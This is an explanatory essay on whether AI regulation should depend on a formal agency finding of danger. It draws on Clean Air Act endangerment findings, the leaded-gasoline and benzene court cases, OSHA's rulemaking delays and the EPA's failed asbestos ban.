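# Should AI regulation rest on a formal finding of danger?

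## What a formal finding of danger is, and how AI rules might use one

In the United States, a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. Congress often allows an agency to restrict a product, a chemical or a kind of pollution only after the agency has formally decided that it is dangerous enough to meet a test in the statute. This decision is called a threshold finding. Some statutes permit the agency to regulate once it has made the finding, and others require it to. Much of American environmental, workplace and chemical law works this way. Legislators could design rules for artificial intelligence the same way, so that an agency would have to find an AI system dangerous before it could restrict how a company trains, tests or releases it.

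A threshold finding is more than an official's warning because it has legal consequences, which is why people fight over it. Judges generally review only "final" agency action, meaning a decision that ends the agency's deliberation and has legal consequences. Some courts have refused to hear lawsuits over agency press releases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress.

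### One sentence of the Clean Air Act

The best-known example is a sentence in the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution (*Emission Standards for Moving Sources*, U.S. Code, 2023). Under it, the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new motor vehicles that, in his judgment, causes or contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Lawyers call this judgment an endangerment finding.

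The sentence has five parts, and anyone drafting a finding for AI would have to fill in all of them. A provision on fuels in the same Act has nearly the same danger test but a different outcome.

| Part | New motor vehicles | Fuels and fuel additives |
|---|---|---|
| Thing judged | An air pollutant from a class of new vehicles or engines | A fuel, an additive, or whatever either one emits |
| Harm | Air pollution that endangers public health or welfare | Air or water pollution that endangers public health or welfare |
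| Degree of certainty | "may reasonably be anticipated" | "may reasonably be anticipated" |
| Who decides | The EPA Administrator | The EPA Administrator |
| What follows | He must set emission standards | He may restrict or ban manufacture and sale |

The wording on certainty covers future harm, so the Administrator doesn't have to show that anyone has already fallen ill. Because "contribute to" is enough, he also doesn't have to show that cars are the only source of the pollution or even the main one. The finding is about a pollutant from a whole class of vehicles, so it still applies when particular cars are replaced. For AI, a finding about one named model would lose most of its use when the company released the next one, while a finding about a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, could still apply to later models.

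The danger sentence does not mention cost. Cost comes in one paragraph later, when the Administrator chooses the date on which a standard takes effect. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress did include cost in the test for rebuilding old engines, where the Administrator applies the same endangerment words "taking costs into account". For emission control devices, Congress used a third test, banning any device that "will cause or contribute to an unreasonable risk" to health, welfare or safety. "Will cause" is much harder to show than "may reasonably be anticipated". The section therefore contains three versions of the danger test, and small differences in wording determine how much an agency has to prove.

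The last row of the table shows whether a finding permits the Administrator to act or requires him to. If he concludes that a fuel additive endangers health, he can still leave it on sale. To act on that ground, he must first consider all the relevant medical and scientific evidence available to him, along with other feasible ways of meeting the emission standards. To ban the additive outright, he must also publish a second finding, that the ban won't push drivers to a substitute that is as harmful or worse. For new vehicles, the finding itself requires him to set standards.

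A compelling finding is stronger in one respect, but it also gives an official who doesn't want to regulate a good reason never to make it. Courts have a limited remedy, which is to order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In 2007, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) recounts, the Supreme Court told the EPA either to decide whether greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public or to give a reason for not deciding. The Court did not tell the agency which answer to reach.

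### Three other ways a law can begin to apply

Congress can skip the finding and write the limit itself. It did so for cars of model years 1977 through 1979, which could emit no more than 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The EPA did not have to prove danger before enforcing those limits. For AI, the usual candidate is a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. That amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure cited in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems by statistical means.

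A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and nobody has to argue about evidence. But compute measures the size of a training run, and danger depends on what the finished model can do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, lists as one of its main difficulties that a compute threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models.

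Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the agency to the maker. When evidence is missing, a product that needs a licence stays off the market, whereas one that the agency can restrict only after a formal finding of danger stays on sale. American drug law made this shift in 1938. After a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Aircraft makers face a similar rule.

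*Certified Safe* adapts the aircraft procedure to AI. A company planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need the regulator's authorization. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, the regulator would check the results, and a model that passed would get a document setting the conditions of its release. Because a compute threshold still determines who needs authorization, the scheme combines two of the routes. *Certified Safe* also concedes that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements and to devise experiments that reliably demonstrate them. These weaknesses in testing would hold back safe models under a licence, where the company must prove safety, and let dangerous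 ones through under a rule that requires the regulator to prove danger.

The Clean Air Act's fuel provision takes a middle course. Once the EPA has designated a fuel or additive for registration, nobody may sell it unregistered, and the agency must require the manufacturer to test for effects such as cancer and birth defects. Once the manufacturer complies, the agency must register the product. The manufacturer therefore pays for the evidence, but the agency still has to prove the danger. This split is attractive for AI because the companies hold most of the relevant information.

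The remaining route is a general duty on everyone to take reasonable care, with courts judging breaches after the harm. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that AI companies already face some liability for negligence. The duty adapts to any technology because nobody needs to define the danger in advance. Its weakness is timing, because a person has to be injured, then sue, then prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury. That can work tolerably for a faulty product, but it works badly for a catastrophe, where the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

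### How an agency makes a rule, and how courts check its facts

An agency may publish a threshold finding inside a rule or before it. The default rulemaking procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out the steps. The agency publishes the proposed rule's terms and legal authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may comment, usually for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change its proposal. It then publishes the final rule, a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and its answers to the comments. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. For significant rules, a White House office reviews both the proposal and the final text before publication, partly to make sure they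 fit the President's policy.

The fixed waiting periods for making a rule total only about two months, but gathering evidence and answering objections can take far longer. Repealing a rule requires the same steps as creating one. An agency may go straight to a final rule when the full process would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and a regulator facing a newly dangerous AI model would surely want to use that exception.

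Someone then sues the agency and must show a concrete injury that the court can trace to the agency's action. A company that has to obey a new rule can usually do this easily, but a citizen who thinks the agency should have been stricter often can't, because courts tend to turn away people who assert only the public interest. Findings of danger are therefore more likely to face a challenge than refusals to make them.

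The judges look at both the law and the facts. Since the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024, they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic or political weight. An agency that tried to govern AI through an old statute written for something else would face both obstacles.

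Judges review an agency's factual findings under two tests, both from the Administrative Procedure Act. Most rules get arbitrary-and-capricious review. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. They check that the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. An agency fails if it relied on factors that Congress didn't intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. It can also fail by not adequately answering a significant public comment. Judges may consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend a weak finding with better arguments later.

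The other test is substantial evidence. Under the U.S. Code, a court must set aside findings "unsupported by substantial evidence" in cases that the agency decided on the record of a formal hearing. Congress has also applied this test to ordinary rules under some statutes, including those on workplace safety and toxic chemicals. The judge reads the whole record, including evidence against the agency's conclusion, and asks whether a reasonable person could accept that conclusion. Courts have treated this as the stricter test under some statutes.

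Suppose an agency relied on three laboratory studies, which critics called unrealistic, to find that a class of AI models could help an amateur make a pathogen. A judge applying arbitrary-and-capricious review would mainly ask whether the agency took the criticism seriously and explained why it still trusted the studies. A judge applying substantial-evidence review would look more closely at whether the three studies are enough to support the finding. Neither judge would decide for herself whether the models are dangerous.

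Courts give a later government the same leniency when it changes policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, a case about broadcasting rules, the Supreme Court held that a change of policy doesn't call for tougher review than a new policy. The agency must give a reasoned explanation for the change, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

### Where AI stands in American law

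No federal statute yet contains a threshold finding for AI models, whether one that permits regulation or one that compels it. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation. That same week, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The mood has since shifted. On 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a plan from members of both parties. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills, all still proposals, that would let the government block dangerous models.

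The United States instead has a mixture of presidential orders, voluntary agreements and state law. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the order was reversed in January 2025, when the presidency changed hands. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. A second order followed in September, along with an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said he would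 rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

In practice the arrangement may be stricter than that sounds. One of the three bills would require government approval before any release, and Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

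Congress could still choose any of the four routes, or combine them. The case for a threshold finding depends on how such findings have fared elsewhere, and four questions apply to each. How much proof did the agency need, and would tests of an AI model's abilities have been enough, given that the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened? How long did the finding take, from the first serious evidence to a rule in force? What happened in court? What happened when the government changed? The EPA, for example, made its greenhouse gas finding in 2009, a federal appeals court upheld it in 2012, and the EPA repealed it in February 2026.

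## Leaded gasoline and benzene: how much proof an agency needs

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the EPA act on danger that "may reasonably be anticipated". A year earlier, the agency had won a lawsuit over leaded gasoline by a single vote. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical already known to cause leukemia at high doses, because the regulator had not found that the risk at ordinary doses was significant. In both cases the regulator acted on incomplete science.

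### Lead in gasoline

Refiners had added lead to gasoline since 1923 because it allows engines to run at higher compression. By the mid-1970s about 90 percent of American motor gasoline contained it, according to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The companies hardly disputed that lead is poisonous in quantity, or that cars emitted most of the lead in the air. But people also get lead from food, and small children get it from peeling paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell whether it came from exhaust or food, so nobody could prove that gasoline had made a particular child sick. Everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give people large doses to get faster results.

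In 1970 Congress allowed the EPA to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on lead, and proposed them a year later. It then concluded that it could not identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health, so in January 1973 it proposed the rule again, this time arguing that exhaust added significantly to a total lead exposure that was already too high. That October, a court ruling in an environmental group's lawsuit gave the agency 30 days to decide. The EPA issued the final rule in November 1973, cutting lead in stages over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. It found that leaded exhaust presents "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children.

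The evidence was a patchwork. The EPA took 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as its warning level, about half the level at which doctors saw unmistakable poisoning. It then calculated how much lead in the air would bring someone to that level:

- In an old experiment, a man who swallowed 600 micrograms of lead a day reached 40 in his blood. The body absorbs about a tenth of swallowed lead, so he was absorbing about 60 a day.
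- An ordinary diet supplies 20 to 30 of those 60.
- Someone who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day, and absorbs 30 percent of the lead in it, gets another 30 if the air holds 5 micrograms per cubic metre (20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30). Parts of several large American cities had air like that.

Two laboratory studies, the only ones that accounted for what the volunteers ate, gave results close to these calculations. In population surveys, blood lead rose with air lead within a metropolitan area, but not from one area to another. New Yorkers, for example, breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less in their blood. For children, the EPA had only a hypothesis that lead from exhaust settles into street dust, which toddlers then swallow. The agency admitted that it could not establish every link.

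Ethyl Corporation, other makers of lead additives, and refiners sued. In January 1975, a panel of three judges voted two to one to overturn the rule as arbitrary and capricious. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four.

Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority. The companies mainly argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law that regulates danger is precautionary and the agency may act before anyone is hurt.

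As a fallback, the companies argued that harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected that too, and his reason is the part of the opinion that matters most for rare catastrophes. He wrote that danger has two components, probability and severity, and that the public may be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as from a greater risk of a lesser harm. He described the necessary probability as inversely proportional to the harm. This means an agency may act when the probability multiplied by the size of the harm is large enough, though Wright never said how large. A 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths then counts as much as a 10 percent chance of a hundred.

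Wright borrowed the idea partly from *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 case about a company that was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied nearby towns with drinking water. Doctors knew that inhaled asbestos causes cancer. The theory that swallowed fibres do too was unproved, but the appeals court still ordered the company to stop within a reasonable time. Wright also limited the principle in a footnote, so a horrifying outcome doesn't justify regulation if its probability is small enough. An earlier panel of his court had judged the worst class of nuclear reactor accident so unlikely that the government could give it minimal attention in an environmental study.

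Ethyl's other legal argument was that exhaust had to be dangerous "in and of itself". Wright gave the example of people who would have a blood lead level of 30 from air alone and 30 from food alone. Neither source would be a threat by itself, but the combined level of 60 would be. On Ethyl's reading, the EPA could never have restricted any single source.

Rather than look for one decisive study, Wright asked whether many inconclusive ones, taken together, gave the agency a rational basis for regulating lead. He was applying arbitrary-and-capricious review, a lenient test, and acknowledged that the court might well have upheld a decision *not* to regulate lead on the same 10,000-page record. He noted that scientists usually want 95 percent certainty before they call something a fact, while a civil jury needs 51 percent, and he thought an agency writing rules should have at least as much latitude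 as the jury.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey's dissent attacked the evidence rather than the idea of precaution. An EPA scientist had calculated that air explained only 3 percent of the difference in blood lead between city and suburb. Several studies had reached the agency within weeks of the deadline, too late for outsiders to criticize them properly. Wilkey called the rule "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance", though he would have let the EPA try again with better data. He had a point about the dust hypothesis, which the agency itself called no more than consistent with the evidence. His objection was weaker on inhaled lead, where the calculations and the laboratory studies agreed. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted the close vote and the judges' deep disagreement.

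Congress settled the disagreement over the law in 1977, when it replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" and put the same phrase into several other parts of the Clean Air Act, including the section on new vehicles. The Supreme Court's 2007 ruling on greenhouse gases described the change as Congress's approval of the *Ethyl* decision. Wright had read the section on national air quality standards, which then covered pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, as requiring proof of actual harm, but the amendment gave that section the forward-looking test too. The fuels section also gained the words "causes, or contributes", which ended the argument that lead had to be dangerous by itself. The 2009 finding on greenhouse gases rested on the 1977 wording.

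### Benzene at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, sets limits on what American workers may breathe. Its 1970 statute defines a safety standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic materials, a separate provision requires OSHA to set the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure.

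Benzene is a solvent, a raw material for plastics and pesticides, and an ingredient of gasoline. In 1971 OSHA adopted an existing private standard of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. That limit was meant to prevent blood disorders other than cancer. By 1976 the government's research institute for workplace health considered the link between benzene and leukemia conclusive. In 1977 it reported at least five times the expected number of leukemia cases among workers from two Ohio factories. In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

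OSHA justified the limit by its general policy on substances that cause cancer. It presumed that no amount was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and set each limit as low as the industry could technically and financially manage. The policy did not require evidence that anyone had contracted leukemia at 10 ppm. The Ohio workers had breathed more benzene than OSHA first thought, and the agency conceded that their cases did not show a cancer risk below 25 ppm. One other study, by Dow Chemical, pointed to harm at low doses. It found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be normal, and none of the three men seemed to have breathed more than 9 ppm. But the Dow researchers doubted that benzene was to blame, since the men had probably handled other carcinogens and there were no leukemia deaths among Dow's more heavily exposed workers.

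An industry witness estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among some 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected his estimate without supplying one of its own. It said that it could not draw a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the chance of illness, but that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable". It did estimate that reducing the exposure of about 35,000 people would cost about $266 million in equipment, up to $205 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. For the 300 workers in benzene-producing refineries, the initial cost was $82,000 per worker.

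The Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, which two justices joined in full and Lewis Powell in large part. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency. A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the result "lengthy and confusing".

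Stevens started from the definition, under which a standard must be necessary for "safe" employment. OSHA must therefore first find that the workplace is unsafe, he reasoned. "Safe" doesn't mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. He concluded that OSHA must make a threshold finding of a *significant* risk that the new limit would remove or reduce. If the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, he wrote, the risk is plainly insignificant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour with 2 percent benzene will kill, a reasonable person might well want to do something about it. Stevens left it to OSHA to draw a line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

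OSHA had the burden of showing that long-term exposure at 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. "More likely than not" referred to whether the risk existed, and the risk itself could be as small as one in a thousand. OSHA did not have to show that a given worker would probably get leukemia. Stevens wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". He said OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or wait for deaths, and could choose cautious assumptions if reputable scientists backed them.

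Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by three others. He thought Stevens had turned a definition into a requirement that Congress never wrote, and had given too little weight to the explicit instruction that "no employee" should suffer. He also objected that science can sometimes show that a risk exists before it can show the risk's size. OSHA could not then make the finding Stevens required, and workers would go on breathing the chemical until somebody had better data. Stevens answered that on the government's theory, any suspected carcinogen, at any dose, would justify the most expensive controls an industry could survive. There were thousands of such substances in American workplaces. Both objections seem partly right, because each man described what the other's rule would do when the evidence was incomplete.

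### Which words made the difference

| | Lead in gasoline (1973 rule) | Benzene at work (1978 rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger test in the statute | Emissions "will endanger" public health | Standard "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for "safe or healthful" work |
| What the agency concluded | Exhaust presents a significant risk of harm | Benzene causes leukemia, and nobody has proved any level safe |
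| How it chose the limit | Stepped down to a level it considered safe | Lowest level it considered feasible |
| Test of the facts | Arbitrary and capricious | Substantial evidence |
| Outcome | Upheld, 5–4 | Struck down, 5–4 |

OSHA lost even though its statute was more protective than the EPA's. OSHA had a duty to make sure that no employee suffers, while the EPA had only permission to restrict fuels that endanger health. The strength of OSHA's command seems to have hurt its case. The command had no obvious stopping point, and Stevens worried that without one Congress would have handed over so much power that the statute might be unconstitutional. So he found a stopping point in the word "safe". Wright didn't have to add anything to the EPA's statute, because "endanger" already includes a notion of risk.

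The standard of judicial review also mattered. OSHA's statute requires substantial evidence, and Wright noted that he did not need to decide whether the lead evidence would have met that standard.

But much of the difference comes from what the two agencies did. The EPA explicitly found "a significant risk of harm", which is very nearly the finding that Stevens wanted from OSHA seven years later. OSHA declined to make such a finding because it believed its policy made one unnecessary. If the EPA had argued that lead is a poison and that the industry must prove a safe level, it could easily have lost its one-vote majority.

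OSHA's second attempt supports this reading. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) set the same limits as the 1978 rule, 1 ppm on average over the working day and 5 ppm for short exposures, but this time the agency had more data and a risk estimate. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), a magazine article for industrial hygienists, OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, and did not go lower only because of feasibility. That is ten times the risk that Stevens had offered as an example of a significant one. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the old limit of 10 ppm would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000. The industry witness's forecast of two deaths every six years isn't directly comparable, because it covered 30,000 workers, most of whom breathed far less than the limit allowed. Still, the two figures together make it hard to believe that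 the risk in 1978 was trivial.

The statute and the limits on workers' exposure did not change between the two rules. The finding took nine and a half years, during which an estimated 9,600 American workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene and another 370 breathed more than 10 ppm, according to *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, an epidemiological study.

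Meanwhile, OSHA won on a question Stevens had left open, whether the agency must also show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to. Once OSHA finds a significant risk, it must reduce that risk as far as feasible, and cost matters only if it would threaten the industry itself.

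### One finding for each of 428 substances

Meanwhile, OSHA had fallen far behind in setting exposure limits. It had taken most of its limits in 1971 from older federal rules, which came from a private association's 1968 recommendations. By 1988 it had completed only 24 new health standards for particular substances, and it said that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at that pace. In 1989 it tried to catch up with a single rule covering 428 substances, which tightened 212 limits, created 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged. It estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

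In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out all the exposure limits that OSHA had set in one proceeding. Companies had sued because they thought the limits too strict, and the main federation of unions had sued because it thought many of them too weak. The judges accepted that OSHA could handle many substances in one proceeding and that effects such as severe eye and throat irritation count as material harm. But they rejected a single finding of significant risk for the whole group. For each limit, OSHA had to give some estimate of the risk from that substance at existing exposures and some explanation of why the risk was significant.

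OSHA had weak evidence for some of its limits. It based the limit for bismuth telluride on a single animal study that found almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. For vegetable oil mist and aluminium welding fumes it cited no studies at all. For other substances it divided the lowest harmful dose by a "safety factor" without explaining how it chose the factor. Some limits were also too lax. For vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, OSHA itself calculated that its new limit would leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and it said it had no time for a closer analysis.

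OSHA replied that nobody had precise dose-response models for most substances that harm people without causing cancer. The judges were not persuaded, because OSHA had estimated the risks of lead and cotton dust. They conceded that a combined rule might have been the only practical way to update the limits. If so, they wrote, OSHA needed to ask Congress for a different statute.

The same decision shows how much firmer the significant-risk test had become in twelve years. Stevens had offered a risk of one in a thousand as an illustration. By 1992 OSHA treated it as the level at which it believed it must regulate, and the court expected at least a risk estimate for every substance. From March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits, as NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a government training course, notes. The 164 newly covered substances were left with no specific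 limit.

The need for individual findings is one reason workplace rules take so long. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 standards from 1981 to 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed added procedural steps, shifting priorities and strict judicial review. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, put the average at seven years and nine months, with more than a quarter of the rules taking over ten years.

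Even ample proof of danger does not get a standard finished if the agency is busy with something else. The 19-year rule was about scaffolding, where the danger of falling was obvious without a dose-response curve. In Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), the GAO's Revae Moran said that the agency sometimes began work on a rule and then set it aside for years. A lawyer for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in the same article that OSHA often consulted employers only after it had finished its risk assessment, which invites a fight later. In 2006, a federal safety board urged OSHA to write a rule on combustible dust. Two years later, burning sugar dust killed 14 workers at a refinery in Georgia, and in 2012 there was still no rule.

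Congress had set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished those in about half the usual time, according to *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, an account by the law firm Littler. The deadlines may not explain all of that difference, since Congress is more likely to set one when the evidence is already strong. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported that OSHA took about 50 percent longer than the EPA to set a standard. A stricter test of the facts could explain that gap, but so could the agencies' differences in staff, budget and much else.

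A finished rule can also be overturned. OSHA issued a standard on ergonomic injuries, such as back strain from lifting, in November 2000 after years of work. Congress and a new president cancelled it four months later.

### Putting a number on something that has never happened

Researchers based the benzene risk estimates on workers who had died. They counted the leukemia cases in a group, estimated how much benzene each person had breathed, fitted a curve to the data and used it to estimate the risk at lower doses. This method works because the harm has already happened many times, to people whose exposure researchers can reconstruct. It can't estimate the risk of an unprecedented accident or attack, because there are no past cases to count.

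An agency can still estimate the probability of an event by estimating the probability of each step that would lead to it and multiplying. Suppose a disaster needs three things to go wrong, each with a chance of about one in ten. The product is one in a thousand, which was Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which would be good precision for something new, the product could be anywhere from about one in 37 to one in 27,000. The agency would have to persuade a judge that the true figure is probably high enough to be significant, and after 1992 the judge would want to know the basis for each estimate. A company's expert could pick lower values with about as much justification.

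Demanding a number therefore tends to favour whoever doesn't have to produce one, which in the benzene case was the industry. It can also give false reassurance, since a very low calculated probability may look like knowledge when it is mostly assumption. But dropping the demand has a drawback too. Without any estimate, OSHA ended up defending a limit on vegetable oil mist that no studies supported, and the public could not tell that limit from a well-founded one.

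Wright dealt with the problem more directly than Stevens. Ethyl had argued that exhaust fumes differ from plagues and hurricanes, which everyone knows from experience can kill. Wright replied in a footnote that an unprecedented threat by definition has no past disasters, and that their absence doesn't show the threat is unreal. Congress had meant to spare the public such disasters. Under his reading, an agency has to give reasons for thinking a risk is significant, but it may rely on theory, partial data and trends, and it doesn't have to quantify the risk.

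Even so, *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining* both extended a known harm to a new situation. Lead had been poisoning people for a long time, and only the scale and the route into the body were new. Asbestos was already proven to kill when inhaled. An agency worried about an AI system that has not yet hurt anyone would have to take the reasoning further than either court did. It would be safer for Congress to write the trade-off between severity and likelihood into the statute, by setting a level of harm above which a stated, lower likelihood is enough, than to rely on a future court to find it in the word "endanger" by one vote.

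## Asbestos and other industrial chemicals: why findings took decades

OSHA's limits apply only at work. In 1976 the Toxic Substances Control Act gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals wherever people are exposed to them. The agency began work on asbestos under the Act in 1979, when doctors already knew that inhaled fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. No asbestos ban under the Act survived an appeal until November 2026, 47 years after that work began.

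### Unreasonable risk and the least burdensome remedy

Under the 1976 text, the EPA first had to find "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk of injury" to health or the environment. It then had to regulate the chemical, but only as far as adequate protection required and by the "least burdensome" means.

Congress did not define "unreasonable", so judges borrowed a test from negligence law. Under that test, an agency may regulate if the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighs the harm that the regulation does to makers and consumers. Judge Wright had also multiplied severity by likelihood for leaded gasoline, but he had not weighed the result against cost. Under the 1976 Act, cost was part of the finding, so a deadly product could present a "reasonable" risk if replacing it was expensive enough.

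The Act also listed the possible remedies, from a complete ban through bans on particular uses, warning labels and record-keeping to a duty to notify buyers. Courts later read the list as a ranking from most to least burdensome.

Two other provisions limited the evidence the EPA could get. Chemicals already on the market could stay there, and the agency generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that many people were exposed to it, before it could order a company to test it. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical, but could go ahead if the agency did nothing in that time. Rothschild (2024), in a history of the Act, writes that the vast majority of industrial chemicals have never undergone safety testing.

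### The ban of 1989 and its defeat

The EPA had ample evidence against asbestos. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies and held public meetings. After concluding that asbestos may cause cancer at any level of exposure, the agency found in 1986 that it posed an unreasonable risk. In July 1989 it banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages, starting with flooring, roofing felt and clothing in 1990 and ending with the last brakes, roof coatings and shingles in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if lives saved later were given less weight, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That works out at between $2 million and $5 million per life.

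Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw the ban out in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court reviewed the ban under the stricter substantial-evidence test.

The judges' main objection was that the EPA had compared only two cases, one with no new rules and one with no asbestos. It had considered five kinds of ban, but they differed only in their dates. The judges said it should have started with the mildest remedy on the list, worked out the costs and benefits, and moved up only if that remedy left too much risk. The EPA had skipped this because it believed no exposure was safe, so it saw no point in calculating intermediate levels. OSHA had reasoned in much the same way about benzene, and lost for a similar reason.

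They also faulted the agency for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. The most likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, and making PVC exposes workers to vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. Brakes were a harder problem because older cars had brakes designed around asbestos, and a study the EPA had commissioned warned that the alternatives might not be safe.

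Then there was the cost. The average for the whole ban hid very large differences between products:

| Product banned | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
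| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit, at a much lower cost per life saved. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the only dispute had been over the EPA's figures for exposure and deaths.

The figures in the table overstate the cost per life, though by how much is unclear. The EPA counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, even though asbestos cancers often appear decades after exposure, and it described lives saved after that as "unquantified benefits". The judges called this period unreasonably short and pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after it ended. But they still used the resulting figures as evidence that the ban was extravagant.

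Finally, the EPA had changed its method for estimating exposure after the hearings closed, so nobody could challenge the new estimates. For gaskets, those estimates accounted for almost 80 percent of the expected benefit.

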